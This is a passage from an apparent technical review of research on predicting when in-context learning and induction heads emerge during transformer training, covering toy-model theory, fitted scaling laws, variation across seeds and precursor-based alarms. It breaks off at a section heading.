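In the staircase model each hidden quantity grows without affecting the others. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) solved the early training of a model in which two quantities drive each other's growth, and tested its predictions on real transformers. They studied sparse attention, in which a model draws on only a few tokens out of many, as induction heads do.

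Each input is a sequence of T tokens, and each token is a list of d random numbers. The correct output is a fixed linear function of the last token, y = W*x_T, so the other tokens are irrelevant to the output. The model has to learn W* and learn to attend to the last position. It has one weight matrix W and one attention score per position, which does not depend on the token's content.

If all scores start equal and W starts at zero, two numbers describe the whole course of training. One is w, the extent to which W has lined up with W*. The other is Δ, the lead of the last token's score over the rest. The share of attention on the last token is

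α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δ))

which starts at 1/T. Under gradient flow, w and Δ obey

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔ/dt = α(1 − α) · [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1)) ]

In each equation, the term with √d comes from the relevant token and the other from the distractions. At the start w is 0 and Δ does not change, because while W is zero the output is zero wherever the model attends. The weight w grows at a rate of only 1/(√d·T), because only 1/T of the attention falls on the relevant token. As w grows, attending to the relevant token begins to lower the loss, so Δ rises. More attention then makes w grow faster, and this feedback ends the plateau.

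To estimate how long that takes, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the equations with a linear approximation around the start. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction f is then

t ≈ (√d·T / 2) · ln(2f·√d·T)

The square root covers d but not T, so the wait is a little more than proportional to the length of the sequence. (This is the version derived in the paper's appendix. The main text leaves out the 2 inside the logarithm, which changes little.)

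The approximation gets the scaling nearly right and the date wrong, even for the toy model itself. With d = 64, T = 512 and f = 0.8, it gives about 18,000 units of time. Zucchet and colleagues also simulated the toy model and fitted the plateau lengths with a power law, a formula in which each factor enters raised to a fixed exponent:

plateau = 1.51 · T^0.99 · B^−0.99 · d^0.49

B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the sequence. With B = 1, the fitted law gives about 5,600 units, less than a third of the estimate.

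The linear approximation ignores that α grows exponentially with Δ. While α is small, it is close to e^Δ/T, and the two equations reduce to dw/dt ≈ e^Δ/(√d·T) and dΔ/dt ≈ we^Δ/(√d·T). Dividing the second by the first gives Δ = w²/2, so w diverges after a time of √(π/2)·√d·T, or about 1.25·√d·T. That is about 5,100 units in the example, close to the simulated value. This estimate has no logarithm, which agrees with the fit, since a logarithm would have pushed the exponents above 1 and 0.5 and they came out slightly below.

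### From the toy model to a transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer on a harder version of the task. The relevant token now sat at a random position in each sequence, and an extra input marked it. They used Adam, and measured the plateau in training steps up to the point where the loss had fallen to a fifth of its starting value. A power law again fitted closely:

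plateau = 0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^−0.80

As in the toy model, longer sequences and larger inputs lengthen the plateau, and repeating the relevant token shortens it, but the sizes of these effects differ. If d grows sixteenfold, the plateau becomes about 3.9 times longer under the toy law and about 36 times longer under the measured one. A forecaster who saw a jump after 1,000 steps at the smaller d and scaled up with the toy exponent would expect the jump at the larger d at step 3,900, but it would come at about step 36,000. For sequence length, the toy law instead overestimates the plateau's length.

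The same group ran further experiments, changing one part of the setup at a time. The table gives the fitted law for each case, without repetition, and how much longer the plateau lasts if d or T grows sixteenfold.

| Trained model | Fitted plateau length | d × 16 | T × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | 1.51 · d^0.49 · T^0.99 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Transformer, one layer and one head, plain gradient descent on batches | 6.42 · d^1.44 · T^1.07 | 54 | 19 |
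| Transformer, one layer and one head, Adam | 1.45 · d^1.31 · T^0.57 | 38 | 4.9 |
| Transformer, two layers and four heads, Adam | 0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 | 36 | 9.2 |
| Transformer, relevant token always in the same place, Adam | 4.20 · d^1.22 · T^0.29 | 29 | 2.2 |

The toy model's exponent for sequence length is fairly accurate for a transformer trained by plain gradient descent, but not for one trained with Adam. Its exponent for d is too small under either optimiser, so Adam can't be the only cause of the gap. Zucchet and colleagues rank the optimiser as the most important influence, followed by the details of the task, then the numbers of layers and heads. On hard versions of the task, Adam ended the plateau almost a hundred times sooner than plain gradient descent.

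The constant factors in the laws do not transfer either. The toy model's plateau length is in continuous time, which is roughly proportional to the number of steps for plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, but there is no such conversion for Adam.

Some exponents are less fragile. The one-third law in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law*, which relates loss to training time when a softmax learns sharply peaked distributions, held approximately under both plain gradient descent and Adam. But the law describes how the loss falls over time, and a forecaster needs to know how long the plateau lasts before that.

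### Repetition in the data

Repetition in the training text makes the forecast date earlier. If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence, the model's initially uniform attention puts B times as much weight on it, and the toy model's equations give a plateau B times shorter. In the transformer, the fitted exponent is −0.80 for B and 0.80 for T. Zucchet and colleagues assumed this match by treating T/B as a single factor, and the resulting formula fits the data closely.

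Repetition across training samples works differently. In this variant, the relevant token is one fixed token with probability p, and random otherwise. The model learns the correct output for that token sooner, which helps it learn to attend to the right position, and the improved attention then speeds up the rest of the learning. In the toy model, this shortens the plateau by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about four when d = 64 and p = 0.5.

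No single power law fitted this kind of repetition in the transformer. Repetition still sped up the jump, and more so for larger d, but the loss curves changed shape and the end of the plateau became harder to define, so Zucchet and colleagues had to raise their threshold from a fifth of the starting loss to four fifths. This makes forecasting harder, because web text is full of repeated names, phrases and whole documents.

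Their last experiment is closer to in-context learning in language models. The prompt lists pairs of tokens, then repeats the first half of one pair, and the model has to supply the second half. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head. For a four-layer transformer without repetition, the number of steps to reach 5% accuracy followed

plateau = 0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

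Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait almost five times as long, whereas the toy model, in which the wait is proportional to sequence length, would predict about twice as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the exponent is so large because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together, each of which slows the other. They also chose the learning rate separately for each setting, since harder settings needed smaller rates, and part of the exponent may come from that. In this task, repetition in the training data made the jump happen up to four times sooner, but too much of it led the model to shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent answer, that fail on data without repetition.

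### Calibrating on small replicas

A developer could train small replicas of a planned run, with the same kind of data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and fit a law to the jumps in them. The law's form would come from theory, but its exponents and other constants would be estimated from the replicas instead of taken from toy models.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) gives a strong example of the method. It studies deep fully connected networks, without attention, trained by gradient flow. The first r layers start with small weights of size ε, and the rest start with weights of ordinary size. The time to leave the first plateau grows as ln(1/ε) if r is 2, and as 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. Waiting times in linear attention follow the same pattern, with r equal to 2 for merged keys and queries and 3 for separate ones. Width, total depth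 and activation function affect only a constant factor, which the theory does not supply. Rawal and DeWeese measured that constant at a single value of ε for each r from 1 to 6, and used it to predict escape times at the other values. The predictions closely matched simulations.

One measurement was enough because everything except ε stayed the same. A replica differs from the full run in width and depth, and the constant can change with both, so the developer would need to train replicas of several sizes and fit a second law for how the constant depends on size. Errors in such a law grow the further it is extrapolated. For example, the fits in the table for the one-layer and two-layer transformers under Adam give exponents of 0.57 and 0.80 for sequence length. Their predictions differ by a factor of 1.9 over a sixteenfold increase in sequence length, and by a factor of almost 5 over a thousandfold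 increase.

By training enough replicas with different seeds, the developer can also estimate how much the date varies by chance. When Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a task whose correct attention pattern they knew, the loss fell in sudden steps, and runs with different seeds learned the parts of the pattern in different orders and at different times. The full run has only one seed, so even a perfectly calibrated law would give a range of dates.

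Runs that end without a jump are harder to use. In the hardest of Zucchet and colleagues' settings, training sometimes reached its limit of 50,000 steps before the transition came. In Baherwani and colleagues' task, each output depends on some of the positions in the input. Their transformers could always learn the task when the number of relevant positions was very small or very large, but by an input length of 32 they could not learn the cases in between. A developer who left such runs out of the fit would get a law biased towards early dates, but including them requires a model that can also predict that no jump will happen.

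Replicas do not help with an ability that appears only in models larger than any of them. The developer would have no jump to fit and no finished circuit to examine, so they would not know which quantity to measure in the full run.

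## How predictable in-context learning is in real language models

Fitting a law to the jumps in many small runs has worked, up to a point, for models trained on ordinary text. The most favourable result is in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026), a peer-reviewed ICML paper. It gives an equation that uses two settings, both chosen by the developer before training starts, to predict when induction heads form.

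### An equation for the onset of induction heads

The equation is

updates before onset ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the batch size, the number of text sequences in each weight update, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. Each update uses B·C tokens, so

tokens before onset ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before the onset by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. This helps to explain why earlier studies found induction heads forming anywhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. (The constant is e^13.26. A preprint by Aoyama and colleagues gave it as 750,000, which does not match its own fitted coefficients.)

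Aoyama and colleagues located the onset by giving each checkpoint a string of 50 random tokens twice in a row. They measured each head's prefix-matching score, which is the share of its attention during the second copy that went to the token an induction head would pick out. They then fitted three straight segments (flat, rising, then level) to the best head's score over training and took the first bend as the onset.

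They trained 29 of the models themselves, with 50, 125 or 350 million weights, each on a billion tokens of web text. Batches ranged from 4 to 512 sequences, and sequences from 32 to 2,048 tokens. Six public Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, brought the total to 35. Three more models, with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, never formed induction heads. The team left them out of the fit, so if the jump happens, the equation predicts when, but it doesn't predict whether the jump will happen.

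Across the 35 models, the predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This figure is slightly inflated because the observed token count is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which also appear in the prediction. In a stricter check, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The predictions accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

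They also trained models with three seeds at six of the settings. The table compares the geometric mean onset with the value from the equation.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the equation | Updates measured | Measured ÷ equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 1.58 |
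| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 1.05 |

The equation's predictions are off by up to 58%, even though one of the three seeds in each row was part of the original fit. The onset varies much less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2% to 16% of the onset, smallest in the row with the worst error. Most of the error therefore comes from the equation rather than chance, and a single trial run at the same settings would usually predict the onset better. The exponents also depend on which runs are fitted. When the team refitted the equation to these six settings alone, the exponent for batch size rose from 0.37 to 0.47.

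The equation omits model size because it had no measurable effect. When Aoyama and colleagues included the number of weights, its exponent came out at −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.13. Over a hundredfold increase in size, that interval is still consistent with the onset shifting by almost a factor of two in either direction. The Pythia models cover the largest sizes but provide limited evidence, because they all share one batch size and one context size. Their checkpoints also skip from step 512 to step 1,000, so onsets that differed by nearly a factor of two could look the same.

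The equation predicts when an attention pattern forms, but the ability that depends on the pattern can come later. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the fit for the accuracy of the model's top guess on the repeated string, and the exponents rose to 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size. With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the accuracy fit predicts onset at about 9,200 updates, three times as late as the attention fit. Accuracy rises only when the model ranks the correct token first, so it misses earlier improvement.

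### Fitted, not derived

Aoyama and colleagues fitted this equation to data rather than deriving it from a theory of training. They took its form, a product of powers, from the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size, and estimated the constant and the exponents by least squares. The solvable models could not have supplied an exponent for B, because they use gradient flow, which follows the average gradient and has no batches.

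The theory even seems to point the other way on context size, since longer sequences lengthened the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' sparse-attention experiments. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts help induction heads form by putting more tokens in each update and more of the text's repetitions within reach. But they suggest that longer contexts also delay induction heads, because the model has to find the right token among more distractors. The artificial tasks that Zucchet and colleagues used isolate this delay.

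If the two helpful effects level off at long contexts, the delay could outweigh them and the equation would fail. Aoyama and colleagues saw a hint of this with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, where the onset seemed to move later again. They say they do not know whether the reversal is systematic. With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size beyond 128 hardly moved the onset. A developer who applied the equation to a run with far more tokens per update would be relying on trends that had already begun to flatten in these experiments.

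OLMo was not part of the fit, so it can be used to test the equation. Its first generation used about four million tokens per update. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, the equation predicts onset at about 300 updates, or 1.3 billion tokens. In Howe's unreviewed analysis, OLMo's copying ability was still below the threshold at 8 billion tokens. If that figure is right, the prediction is too early by a factor of six or more. The version of the equation for accuracy gives almost the same prediction, so the difference between attention and ability doesn't explain the gap. The learning rate might, because the equation leaves it out. All 29 models that Aoyama and colleagues trained had the same peak learning rate and spent the same 1% of training warming up to it. The error is smaller for Pythia, which was part of the fit. The equation predicts onset at step 390, and Howe found almost no induction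 at step 512.

### How much repetition induction heads need

An induction head helps only if text repeats itself, so Aoyama and colleagues also studied how much repetition a model needs. They measured two properties of pairs of neighbouring tokens. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared earlier in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by a different token and the second F by nothing, so the reliability is 0.5.

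They then trained 60 small models on artificial text, each with a different combination of the two. The text followed the word-pair statistics of real web pages, in sequences of 64 tokens. Where the reliability was 0.1, no model formed induction heads, however often tokens repeated. Where the frequency was 0.1, a reliability of 0.3 was enough. The boundary between success and failure approximately follows

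reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

If half of the tokens are repeats, the reliability has to be about 0.2 for induction heads to form, and if only 5% are, it has to be almost 0.5. Near the boundary, other properties of the text determine whether they form. Of nine artificial languages with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one produced induction heads. In that language, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in real text; each token influenced the next; and tokens in the same category behaved alike.

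This boundary doesn't transfer directly to ordinary text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiment, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. The boundary would require a reliability of about 0.3, yet models trained on that text with 64-token contexts did form induction heads. The averages probably miss an important difference, which is that repetition in real text is concentrated in some passages, such as lists and names, while in the artificial text it was spread evenly.

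Repetition seems to affect how fast induction heads strengthen more than when they start to form. The team selected real 64-token passages so that the share containing at least one repeated pair ranged from 30% to 100%. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster after the onset, and at 30% no induction heads formed. More repetition also tended to go with an earlier onset, but this effect was not statistically significant, and the comparison included only seven runs.

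### Ten seeds at each size

Induction heads are the easy case for prediction. The 50 Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied share the same batch size and context size, so the equation predicts that induction heads form at the same point in training in every run.

In the main task, the prompt shows a string that ends in 9, then repeats it without its last token, and the model has to supply the 9. The point in training at which models learned to do this varied widely between seeds. All ten seeds succeeded only for the models with 160 and 410 million weights.

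Three other tasks showed the same broad pattern but differed in difficulty. Even the smaller models learned early to complete a word that had already appeared in the text, which is almost exactly what induction heads do. Larger models learned to continue a numbered list sooner than smaller ones. In the hardest task, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Most seeds still couldn't do this at around 124 million weights.

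Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different steps, which made the trends harder to see. When they tested several copying prompts, they kept only the seeds that could solve all of them, and at 410 million weights their table lists seven of the ten. The perfect score at that size therefore holds for one prompt, and three of the ten models failed on at least one other. A forecaster would also have to predict the order in which a model learns the prompts.

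### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

Baherwani and colleagues found that just before an ability appears, a model mainly lacks the right attention patterns. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that solved it and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps earlier, replaced only one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They repeated the test for every head and set aside heads that had only shifted more attention to the first token, which is common in transformers. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together.

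Replacing fewer patterns recovered less of the ability, so the ability depends on several heads. In the copying task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, which are the two parts of the induction circuit. In the sentence with two people, one head had attended mostly to the wrong name and switched to the right one.

The test is limited because the replacement patterns came from a model that had already solved the same prompt, and the team chose the 16 heads for their effect on that prompt. The two checkpoints were also close together, so the rest of the network might have become ready only shortly before the jump.

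Experiments on artificial tasks give evidence from training itself. In one, each sequence consists of rows of coloured cells, and the model has to learn that each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. Its plateau grew as the rows got longer, and with 512 cells per row it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added a fixed bias towards the right cells to the attention scores, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length, so the model had spent nearly all of the original plateau learning which cells to attend to.

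This may also explain why larger models learn sooner. On both artificial tasks, more heads led to a lower final loss, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head gives the model a separate chance to find the right pattern. More heads also shorten the plateaus in linear attention. But size doesn't always help. On a task that needs one intricate pattern, one-layer networks succeeded, while networks with 8 or 12 layers had made no progress after 10,000 steps.

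### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Some seeds may need more training than they get, but others seem to settle on a different solution. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which Baherwani and colleagues built on, used far more seeds and tested whether the finished model had the ability. In one experiment, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between.

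Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which varies continuously, and still found the two groups. The split therefore isn't an artefact of marking answers right or wrong.

The split between failed and successful runs can make gradual progress look sudden. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually. The smallest models that succeeded had three layers in one series and two heads per layer in another, and success became usual only in larger models. In a counting task, one seed's accuracy leapt between two neighbouring sizes while another's rose in nearly a straight line. Someone who trained a single model at each size could have reported either a sudden emergence or a smooth trend.

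Training many large language models from scratch would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took already trained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training the whole network on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, runs of the model with half a billion weights fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it could not produce answers in the required form, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored at least 25% in every run. The overall training loss formed a single smooth group, with no sign of the split.

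This is weaker evidence about full training runs, because the 80 versions shared almost all of their pretrained weights and the split was mainly about the answer format, which is a small thing to learn. But it suggests that chance still matters in models of this size, at least for abilities near the limit of what the data can teach.

Larger models can vary more than smaller ones. In a test of English grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained models on sentences that fit both the real rule and a simpler one based on word order. Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most models with six layers applied the real rule every time, but a few applied the word-order rule every time. Each larger model was more consistent, but it was harder to say in advance which rule it would learn.

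### What each result predicts

The equation is compatible with the variation across seeds because the studies measure different things. Aoyama and colleagues predict when the first heads begin to match repeated tokens, which happens early in almost every run because ordinary text is full of repetition. Baherwani and colleagues measure when a model's top answer to one prompt becomes correct, which for most of their tasks takes several heads and happens much later. Zhao and colleagues test whether the model has the ability at the end of training.

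Aoyama and colleagues fitted their equation on a logarithmic scale to onsets that ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of updates. An error of 60% looks small on such a plot, but for a developer it could mean that a jump expected in week ten arrives in week sixteen. The equation also uses only a run's settings, so it can't explain differences between runs with the same settings.

The two teams disagree more directly about model size. Aoyama and colleagues found that size did not affect when induction heads appeared in models with 50 million to 6.9 billion weights, while Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned to copy sooner in models with 14 to 410 million. Both could be right if the attention pattern starts to form at about the same time in every model and the full set of heads then forms faster in larger ones. Nobody has tested this by measuring both events in the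 same runs.

### Training one large model once

A frontier training run is a single draw from a distribution that nobody has seen at that scale. Even if the full run behaved like one more small replica, it would have a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of jumping earlier than all of ten replicas, and an 18% chance of jumping either earlier or later than all of them. A developer would need 19 replicas for their range to contain the full run's jump date 90% of the time.

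Ten seeds are also weak evidence of whether an ability will appear at all. An ability that arises in one run out of five would be absent from all ten replicas about 11% of the time. If the ability is dangerous, missing it is the more serious mistake, because the developer would have no reason to prepare. A single earlier model is weak evidence too. If last year's model lacked an ability, it may have been too small, or the ability may have failed to appear by chance, and a new run of the same size could have it.

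Every seed of the largest Pythia models learned the copying task, but this is limited reassurance for a frontier developer. Copying is easy for a model of 410 million weights, and the developer worries most about abilities that smaller models don't have. A frontier model may be near the minimum size for those abilities, and Zhao and colleagues found that outcomes varied most near the minimum size. There is little evidence for this in large models, since nobody has published many seeds of one.

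Only measurements taken during the run can narrow estimates of whether and when in-context learning will appear, because by then the random seed's effect on the weights has started to show.

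## Forecasting from a precursor circuit inside the run

In-context learning is suited to measurement during a run because part of the circuit behind it forms before the rest. The induction head in that circuit depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

The previous-token head is therefore a precursor, a measurable internal structure that forms before the ability that depends on it. A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the token before the current one. A model can have several previous-token heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), for example, describes a small model with two, which work with two induction heads. A forecaster therefore uses the highest score among the heads in the early layers.

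Two manuscripts from July 2026 use this head to predict when the induction jump will happen. Howe tested how well it forecasts the jump in many small runs. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) offers a theory of why the delay between the head and the jump should be regular. Like Howe, Dong is an independent researcher working alone, and the preprint has no known peer review.

### Thirty runs that differ only in seed

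Howe's 30 small transformers had two layers each and learned an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. The distances vary because the repeats in Howe's first version came at a fixed distance, which let models copy them without induction.

Howe dated each run's jump to when its copy advantage reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. Copy advantage is how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats, and 2 nats means about seven times as much probability on the correct token. The alarm went off when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

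Across the 30 runs, the order of the alarms closely matched the order of the jumps (correlation 0.977, 95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the jump. The rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case its alarm came 25 steps after the jump. The models' copying also improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of this improvement did not predict when the jump would come (correlation −0.03).

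The equation of Aoyama and colleagues uses only a run's settings, so it would give all 30 runs the same date, and the precursor can do better. Howe used half of the runs to set an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, meant to contain 90% of jumps, and it contained all 15 jumps in the other half. That interval is 300 steps wide, while the jumps across all 30 runs were spread over 1,750 steps. But chance made little difference to these runs, since the latest jump took only 1.31 times as long as the earliest, so the precursor's advantage over a single fixed date was small in absolute terms.

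### Blocked runs and blind tests

Howe also trained 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so nothing rewarded induction. The other five had only one layer, which is too few to form the circuit. None of the 15 set off the alarm, but the sample is small. A rule with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would raise no alarms in 15 such runs about one time in five.

Howe had predicted in writing beforehand that previous-token heads would form even in the ten runs without repetition and cause false alarms, but their scores in those runs never rose above 0.061. When each token depends only on the one before it, a model can predict the next token from the current one without attending to earlier tokens, so a previous-token head was useful only where text repeated.

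Howe then fixed the whole rule, including the interval, and applied it once to new runs with different settings. One test used wider models and a less repetitive version of the language, and another used a new language.

| Test | Runs with a jump | Jumps inside the interval | Rank correlation | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 30 | 15 of 15 held-out runs | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
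| Wider model, less repetition | 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New language | 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

The rule passed both tests, and nine out of ten is what a 90% interval should achieve. Howe recorded every prediction and rule in a public code repository before the runs existed. This makes it harder to adjust a rule after seeing the results, although no third party oversaw the process.

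### A language that rewards the precursor

The alarm worked partly because previous-token heads were useful in this language only as part of the induction circuit, so their appearance was good evidence that the circuit was forming. Howe therefore designed a language to cause false alarms, in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one. A previous-token head was now useful in every model, whether or not an induction circuit could form.

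The alarm was false in all ten blocked runs, going off between steps 650 and 4,400. Ordinary text is closer to the trap than to the original language, because the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. A previous-token head in a real language model is therefore weak evidence that induction is coming.

Howe fixed this by requiring the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying to appear at the same evaluation, a combination Howe had chosen before training the models. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in the original language's ten runs without repetition. In the ten trap-language runs where induction did form, it ranked the jumps perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

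It is unclear why the combination worked so well. The slight early improvement in copying carried no timing information in the original language, and alone it caused brief false alarms in two of ten runs in the trap language. But in the trap language the previous-token head can form very early, so the copying signal probably determined when most alarms went off. Whether a signal carries timing information seems to depend on what else the model is learning, so a developer would have to check this for each kind of data.

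Building the trap took several attempts. One version was so hard to learn that previous-token heads gave no benefit, and another contained so much else to learn that induction did not form before training ended.

### A fraction of the time to the jump

The interval of 825 to 1,125 steps between alarm and jump had held in two new settings, so Howe halved and doubled the learning rate and the batch size to find out what determined it. Halving the learning rate made the interval 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would stretch a gap of 975 steps to more than 2,200, and the old interval would then predict the jump about 1,100 steps too early. The interval had held in the earlier tests because a wider model and a new language happened to leave the pace of training almost unchanged.

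What stayed roughly constant was the ratio. Across 80 runs, including both types of language and all the changes in settings, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to the jump. Half of the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865, and all fell between 0.739 and 0.898. The forecast then becomes

time of jump ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe found this ratio by looking back over finished runs, so it needed testing on new ones. Howe fixed an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, then trained five runs at a new learning rate. All five jumps fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time.

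This interval is much wider than the old one. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, a width of almost 1,400 steps. The jumps in the 30 original runs fell within a range of 1,750 steps, so even without an alarm a forecaster could be nearly as precise. In its tested form, the proportional rule is therefore little help in predicting which seed will jump early. It is more useful when the settings are new and the forecaster has no estimate of when the jump will come.

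The rule also means that early jumps come with short warnings. In a 90-day run, the alarm for a jump on day 60 would sound about nine days before it. The induction jump in large models happens within the first 1 or 2% of training, a little over a day into such a run, so the warning would be about five hours.

Howe has no explanation for the ratio of 0.84. One hypothesis is that different things to learn compete for influence on the weights, so anything that delays induction also lengthens the gap before it. Howe does not know whether the ratio is the same for other abilities or architectures.

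### Precursors in public models

Public checkpoints show the same order of events in larger models trained on ordinary text. In all five Pythia runs that Howe examined, the previous-token head was well formed after 1.07 billion tokens, with a score of 0.37, about ten times its starting level. The models could not yet copy repeated sequences at that point, but by the next checkpoint their copy advantage was 9.7 nats.

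Howe then applied the same thresholds to two generations of OLMo. The first generation had a previous-token score of 0.43 after 8 billion tokens, when its copy advantage was 0.71 nats, below the 2 nats that define the jump. In the second generation, the score was already 0.22 after 1 billion tokens, when the model had no copy advantage. The next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, had the ability. The head came before the ability in all seven models, but the checkpoints are too far apart to give more than a rough estimate of the lead.

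We can't tell from these models whether the precursor predicts differences between runs, because all five Pythia runs jumped in the same gap between checkpoints. In four of the five, the previous-token alarm came earlier than an alarm based on a best-case threshold on the training loss.

The ability later weakened in the Pythia model with 70 million weights, whose induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Monitoring that stopped after the jump would miss such a loss.

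*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), another single-author preprint, gives the closest independent evidence on timing. Xu tested Pythia and OLMo models with about a billion weights, and OLMoE, a related model that activates only part of its network for each token, at no more than ten checkpoints each. Pythia had at least three strong induction heads by about 6 billion tokens, OLMo by about 23 billion and OLMoE by about 20 billion. The number of previous-token heads in OLMo reached 30 only at 117 billion tokens, but this doesn't contradict Howe, because induction needs only one such head and a count of 30 shows when they became common.

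Xu did find an earlier sign in the heads that later performed induction. Xu measured each head's participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions its output uses. In the Pythia model's strongest induction head, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens. The head's induction pattern was still weak at 1.07 billion tokens and strong at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint Xu tested. All ten of the final induction heads Xu examined had a raised ratio at or before the checkpoint where the pattern appeared. However, Xu chose these heads by looking at the finished models. The ratio also rises in heads that specialise in other things, so it can't indicate which ability is coming.

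Xu also found that the heads that first performed induction overlapped by only about a third with those that performed it at the end of training. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads lost the induction pattern almost entirely. A monitor therefore has to search all heads again at every checkpoint instead of tracking a fixed set.

### Failed forecasts and the distance to frontier models

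Howe also reports failures, most of them from 466 grokking runs. Forecasting worked well when the new runs resembled those used to build the forecaster. The best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay.

Forecasting broke down when Howe changed the training method. The size of a network's weights had been a good indicator of when the jump would come in ordinary runs, but some of the changes held that size constant while the network still learned to generalise, so a forecaster that used it gave no warning. The measurements that had kept false alarms low stopped working. Alarm thresholds also failed to transfer between the two grokking tasks, arithmetic and the recognition of handwritten digits. On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms at 5% or below, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did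 before their jumps.

A measure that needed no labelled answers looked even better at first, with a lead of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms when Howe repeated the test on new runs. It turned out to have been detecting Howe's changes to the training method.

Howe lists the obstacles to using these results on a frontier model. The most basic is not knowing the precursors. Interpretability researchers had already found the previous-token head, but for most worrying capabilities nobody knows the circuit, let alone which part of it forms first.

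Developers also lack blocked runs at scale. They train one full-size model and have no matching model in which the capability could not form, so they can't measure how often an alarm would be false. Howe thinks they could create blocked runs by removing the relevant material from the training data or by restricting the architecture, and considers a library of these runs the most useful thing developers could take from the work. Howe trained all the models on a single consumer graphics card, but building the library at frontier scale would be expensive.

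Even with a known precursor, a developer would need to recalibrate the alarm after any change that affects the pace of training. Howe suggests combining the circuit signal with a behavioural signal. The developer would train many small models with different seeds, along with some blocked runs (including traps), then fit the proportional interval and fix the rule before the real run. All of this has been tried only for induction, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and the blind tests changed only one or two settings at a time.

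### Formation as a rare event

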